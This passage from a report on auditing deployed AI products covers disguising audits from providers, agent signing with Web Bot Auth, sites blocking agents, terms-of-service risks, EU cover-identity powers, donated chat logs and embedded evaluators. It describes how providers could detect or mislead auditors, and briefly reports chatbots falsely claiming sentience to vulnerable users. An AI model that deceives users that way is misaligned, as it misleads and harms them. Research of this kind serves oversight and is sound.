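On a consumer chatbot, the provider supplies a real system prompt and real tools, so borrowed prompts and DISH add nothing. The auditor writes only the user's messages, and examples of real messages did little to improve those. Critique refinement could help, but it normally uses the target model as critic. Asking the provider's own model 19 times per turn whether a draft looked like an audit would leave a clear record of the audit in the provider's logs. Using another company's model or an open one would avoid this, but that critic might not flag everything the target would flag. The extra work also slows the conversation, and in the most elaborate versions more than five minutes could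 pass between the target's turns.

DISH is more useful for auditing coding agents that run on the customer's computer, because the auditor controls that computer and can intercept tool calls there, while the provider receives requests from a genuine copy of the program. The auditor cannot replace the results of commands that run on the provider's servers.

Continuation audits and replayed conversations require the auditor to supply replies that the target never wrote. Many APIs accept such a history, but a consumer app usually lets users add only new messages. An audit through the API may also miss the system prompt and safety filters that the app's customers get. Sheahan and Carroll included OpenAI's full set of safeguards when they checked WildChat against real traffic, but they accessed the 15 models from different companies through APIs.

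A provider could notice that its logs don't contain the earlier replies in a conversation, although this also happens when a customer switches from another company's model. It could also search incoming requests for text from WildChat or SWE-Chat, since both collections are public.

None of these methods disguises the account or network behind an audit. Replaying thousands of real conversations can even make an account more conspicuous, because the conversations contain the jobs, worries and writing habits of thousands of people. An API account could show that mixture if it belonged to a company with its own chatbot, but hardly any consumer account would.

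## Declared, undercover and inside access for auditors

Auditors who identify themselves to the audited party need no disguise, but they see only what that party chooses to show a known auditor. Other auditors stay undercover, work through people who already use the product, or persuade the provider to give them access to its systems.

### How an agent signs its requests

Anyone can put an AI company's name in a User-Agent. Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard that lets an agent back up its name with a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which works as follows:

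1. The agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. The agent adds three lines to each request: a signature made with the private key, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature against it. It can store the key for later visits.

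A valid signature shows that whoever controls the address vouches for the key that signed the request, but not who runs the agent or whether they mean well. An operator can also abandon one address and start again at another. The protocol is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them across visits. The address stays the same when an operator changes keys, so a website can link all of an auditor's signed sessions.

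A signature has to cover at least the website's name and the key's address. If it covers nothing else, someone who copied the request could pose as the auditor on any page of that website until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents can further reduce the risk by also signing the page's path.

Meunier and Major list "providing different content to bots" among the protocol's uses. An honest site might send agents a plain version of a page that is easier to read, but a site that wants to deceive an auditor needs the same information. Once it knows which address belongs to the auditor, it can recognise every signed session without mistaking any customer for the auditor. None of the detectors in earlier sections could do this.

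### Who signs, and who gets recognised

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, took up the draft in September 2026, but it is not yet a standard, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*. Companies had already started using the method. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI and an Amazon service for running agents sign their requests, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures. Google signs only some of its agent's requests. In *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, Google advises sites to keep checking network addresses and User-Agents too.

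Most agents do not identify themselves so clearly. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is AI. Six used a User-Agent like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses.

A valid signature does not guarantee entry either, because each site decides which signers to admit. Many sites leave that decision to Cloudflare, which keeps a directory of agents it recognises. In *The age of agents*, Cloudflare defines a "signed agent" as one that generally takes directions from an end user, not from a single company or entity. An auditor agent working for a research institute might not qualify, though the institute could apply to Cloudflare's separate programme for verified bots.

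Agent Community, a site for developers, criticises both programmes as gatekeeping. Operators must apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic. If they stop sending it, Cloudflare removes them from the directory. A search engine can easily meet these conditions, but an auditor who runs a few hundred sessions and then spends three months analysing them may not.

Some companies want agents to disclose more than a signature reveals. Akamai points out that Web Bot Auth shows where a request comes from, and it supports a further protocol, KYA, that shows who is behind an agent and why the agent is acting. An auditor who used KYA honestly would have to disclose the audit.

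### The blocks of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Meta released Muse, a free personal agent that can shop and book for its user. Arkose Labs' *Our response to the OpenAI-led open letter on cyber defense* classes Muse as a well-meaning agent that does not identify itself to websites. Amazon blocked Muse within weeks. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), reported that users of agents from OpenAI, xAI and the start-up Instinct also had trouble on Amazon.

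JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab cited security as a reason for keeping agents out. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said that some agents used shared login details and read the screen to move money, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026). Yelp admits only agents that pay to license its data. eBay forbids unauthorised agents from buying on someone's behalf. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) describes news publishers' tighter rules as a response to bot traffic that now rivals traffic from human readers.

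Some blocks may have been accidental. Muse ran into checks at Walmart, a Meta partner, which said it had not designed them to stop Muse. The Verge reported that Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets, but Delta said only that it had no booking connection for outside agents and did not confirm that it was blocking any on purpose. A blocked auditor agent is therefore not proof that the company objects to being audited, or even that anyone there decided to refuse the agent.

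Other companies let agents in, though often through business deals. Meta arranged for Muse to shop at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, and Shopify opened its network of shops to AI agents. An auditor has no customers to offer in such a deal. Meta and others are also working on a common standard for authorised agents, according to 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026).

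These accounts rely on company statements and users' complaints, so they don't show what share of sites block agents. The 21% refusal rate that Chen and colleagues measured on popular sites is better evidence, although it covers only page visits, not purchases.

### Announced or shut out

Chen and colleagues conclude that until agents can prove their identity, AI companies' practice of naming them will be a liability for everyone except those companies. A signed auditor agent is more likely to get in, but the site can then identify the auditor. Leaving the agent unsigned avoids this disclosure but risks refusal. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is not evidence of anything about the sender, but they leave sites free to treat unsigned visitors as they like. A site may still recognise an unsigned agent by its behaviour, as Wang and colleagues found.

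An auditor could instead use an agent that many other people use. The site can tell from ChatGPT Agent's signature that a request came through OpenAI's service, but the signature doesn't name the customer. The auditor is then one of many users, but the results apply only to people who use ChatGPT Agent to visit the site. If a shop quotes agents a higher price than it quotes people, the auditor will see only the higher price.

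New tools could weaken this cover. Cloudflare now offers sites a "Hashed User ID" that lets them act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking its other users, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). Cloudflare argues that without the ID, a site sees only the agent and has to bear the cost of fraud and disputed orders. That concern is reasonable, but sites could also use the ID to single out an auditor.

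Web Bot Auth makes little difference when auditors test an AI model through its provider's API, because the provider already knows which account is sending the questions.

### Test accounts and the rules against them

An undercover auditor opens an account as an ordinary customer and doesn't mention the audit. This often breaks the product's terms of service, which may forbid false identities, automated use or attempts to get around safeguards.

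A company can enforce such terms by closing the account, without going to court. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he published near-copies of film scenes that its model had produced. A suspended tester loses the account's history, which takes time to rebuild. Suspensions can also bias the findings if the provider closes the accounts that elicit the most harmful answers.

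The legal risk depends on the country and the type of legal claim. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, American researchers wanted to create fake job-seeker and employer accounts to test hiring websites for discrimination. In 2020, a federal judge ruled that merely breaking the sites' terms would not be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The ruling did not stop the sites from closing the accounts or suing for breach of contract.

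Terms of service also matter in the dispute over shopping agents. Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser. In August 2026 a federal appeals court overturned an order against Perplexity, but the case continues. When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse the following month, it relied on its Conditions of Use. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, says Amazon did so because it could no longer use the anti-hacking law and because Muse had no User-Agent that Amazon could have named in its robots.txt file.

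*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies for two commitments. The first is not to sue people who test their models in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. The second is to protect those testers' accounts from suspension, either by letting trusted outside organisations vet testers or by offering independent review when they close an account.

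Companies can object that a request for dangerous instructions looks the same whether a researcher or a criminal sends it, and that criminals would claim to be researchers. Some evidence supports this, since Anthropic has named security research programmes among the most common routes to fraudulent accounts. The objection is stronger against a blanket exemption than against vetting or review after a suspension.

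Campaigners also asked the US Copyright Office to exempt AI safety research from the ban on circumventing digital locks. The Office recommended against the exemption in 2024. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

A provider can protect auditors from punishment and still recognize them. If a university vouches for a tester's account in advance, the provider knows that the account belongs to a tester. Reviewing suspensions afterward is better for undercover work, because the tester doesn't have to explain the audit until the provider has suspended the account.

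### Cover identities for European regulators

Some regulators have a legal right to pose as customers. Article 14 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which governs checks on products sold in the European Union, requires member states to give their authorities the power to "acquire product samples, including under a cover identity". Authorities may then inspect the samples and reverse-engineer them to obtain evidence.

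Article 74 of the EU's AI Act extends this regulation to the AI systems the Act covers and lets authorities use the power remotely. Article 75 gives the same powers to the European Commission's AI Office when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The regulation was written for physical goods, and it is not obvious what counts as a "sample" of a chatbot that runs on its provider's servers and changes from week to week. The natural reading seems to be that an authority takes a sample by opening an account and recording the answers.

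Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most obligations for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. For now, officials could use a cover identity mainly to check compliance with the Act's bans, such as the one on harmful manipulation, and with some of its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

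There appears to be no published case of an authority using the Article 14 power on an AI service, which is not surprising after four months. EU consumer law may be a better fit, because Regulation (EU) 2017/2394 lets authorities test-purchase goods and services under a cover identity. In the United States, investigators for New Mexico's attorney general posed as children to open social media accounts, and the state used their findings in a 2023 lawsuit against Meta.

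A regulator with a legal right to pose as a customer can still be detected. Uber identified officials from their payment cards and cheap phones, so a regulator's cover identity needs an ordinary card and phone, and preferably some history.

### Asking real users

Auditors can ask real users to donate their conversations instead of inventing fake users. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected donated logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, and classified 391,562 messages. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

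No audit was under way when these conversations took place, so the provider could not have detected one. The conversations also include months of personal history that an auditor agent would struggle to fake. But the researchers couldn't change one detail and repeat a conversation, so they could not show what the chatbot would have told a different person. The percentages also don't apply to users in general, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed. The logs are extremely private. Some messages express suicidal thoughts, and the logs may describe relatives who never agreed to take part.

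A panel can give researchers a more representative sample. The researchers recruit people and record what a product shows them over weeks or months, often with a browser extension. This requires many volunteers and, in practice, some tolerance from the company. About 16,000 people installed Ad Observer, a New York University extension that collected the political ads Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, citing users' privacy and its obligations under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. A Commission official replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

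Researchers who need to choose the questions can pay people to ask them from their own accounts. The accounts are genuine, but a provider may still notice when hundreds of them send the same wording. This method is also slow. If 800 people each asked 20 questions at two minutes per question, the audit would take 533 hours of their time, while software could finish it in an afternoon. Personal history also makes the answers harder to compare. A tester who pretends to be suicidal may leave a false record that affects how the chatbot treats them later.

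### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor with access inside the company can check its logs to see which model handled a session and whether a safety filter activated. The auditor can also read the service's code to see whether it sends some accounts to a different model. With the weights, the auditor can run the model privately and compare its answers with those from the public product, though the company could supply weights other than the ones it uses.

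In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

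OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These limits are understandable, because a report on how a company detects misuse could help people evade detection. But a reader can't judge whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing result. A report delayed by a few months could also appear after the company has replaced the model. The bank comparison is imperfect too, because these arrangements are voluntary, while a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

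Embedded evaluators are the least disguised auditors, because the company knows them by name. A company that wanted to mislead them could keep a system outside the agreed scope or leave it out of the records they can search. This is riskier than falsifying answers to a test account, because employees would have to keep deceiving people who work alongside them and can ask questions. It is still possible, as Uber's employees showed by keeping Greyball secret for years.

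### Comparing the four routes

| Route | What the auditor can hide from the provider | What the auditor can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Declared agent | Only the questions it has not yet asked | How the provider treats a known auditor or agent |
| Undercover account | The audit itself, if the account, traffic and questions all look ordinary | What an invented customer receives |
| Real users | The audit itself, if the conversations took place before it; less if testers ask set questions | What those particular customers received |
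| Inside access | Which records the auditor will check, but not who is checking | How the service handled a session, as far as the agreed access reaches |

Undercover accounts and inside access make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An undercover auditor could record a few hundred sessions and give their times and account names to an embedded evaluator a month later. The evaluator could then look up which model and filters had handled them, and whether the company had marked any of the accounts as a suspected tester. The company would have had no reason to treat the sessions specially unless it recognised them at the time, in which case the logs might show it if nobody had altered them. To make alteration riskier, the undercover auditor could keep a private copy of every answer and withhold it from the evaluator at first, so that the company would not know which answers its logs had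 to match.
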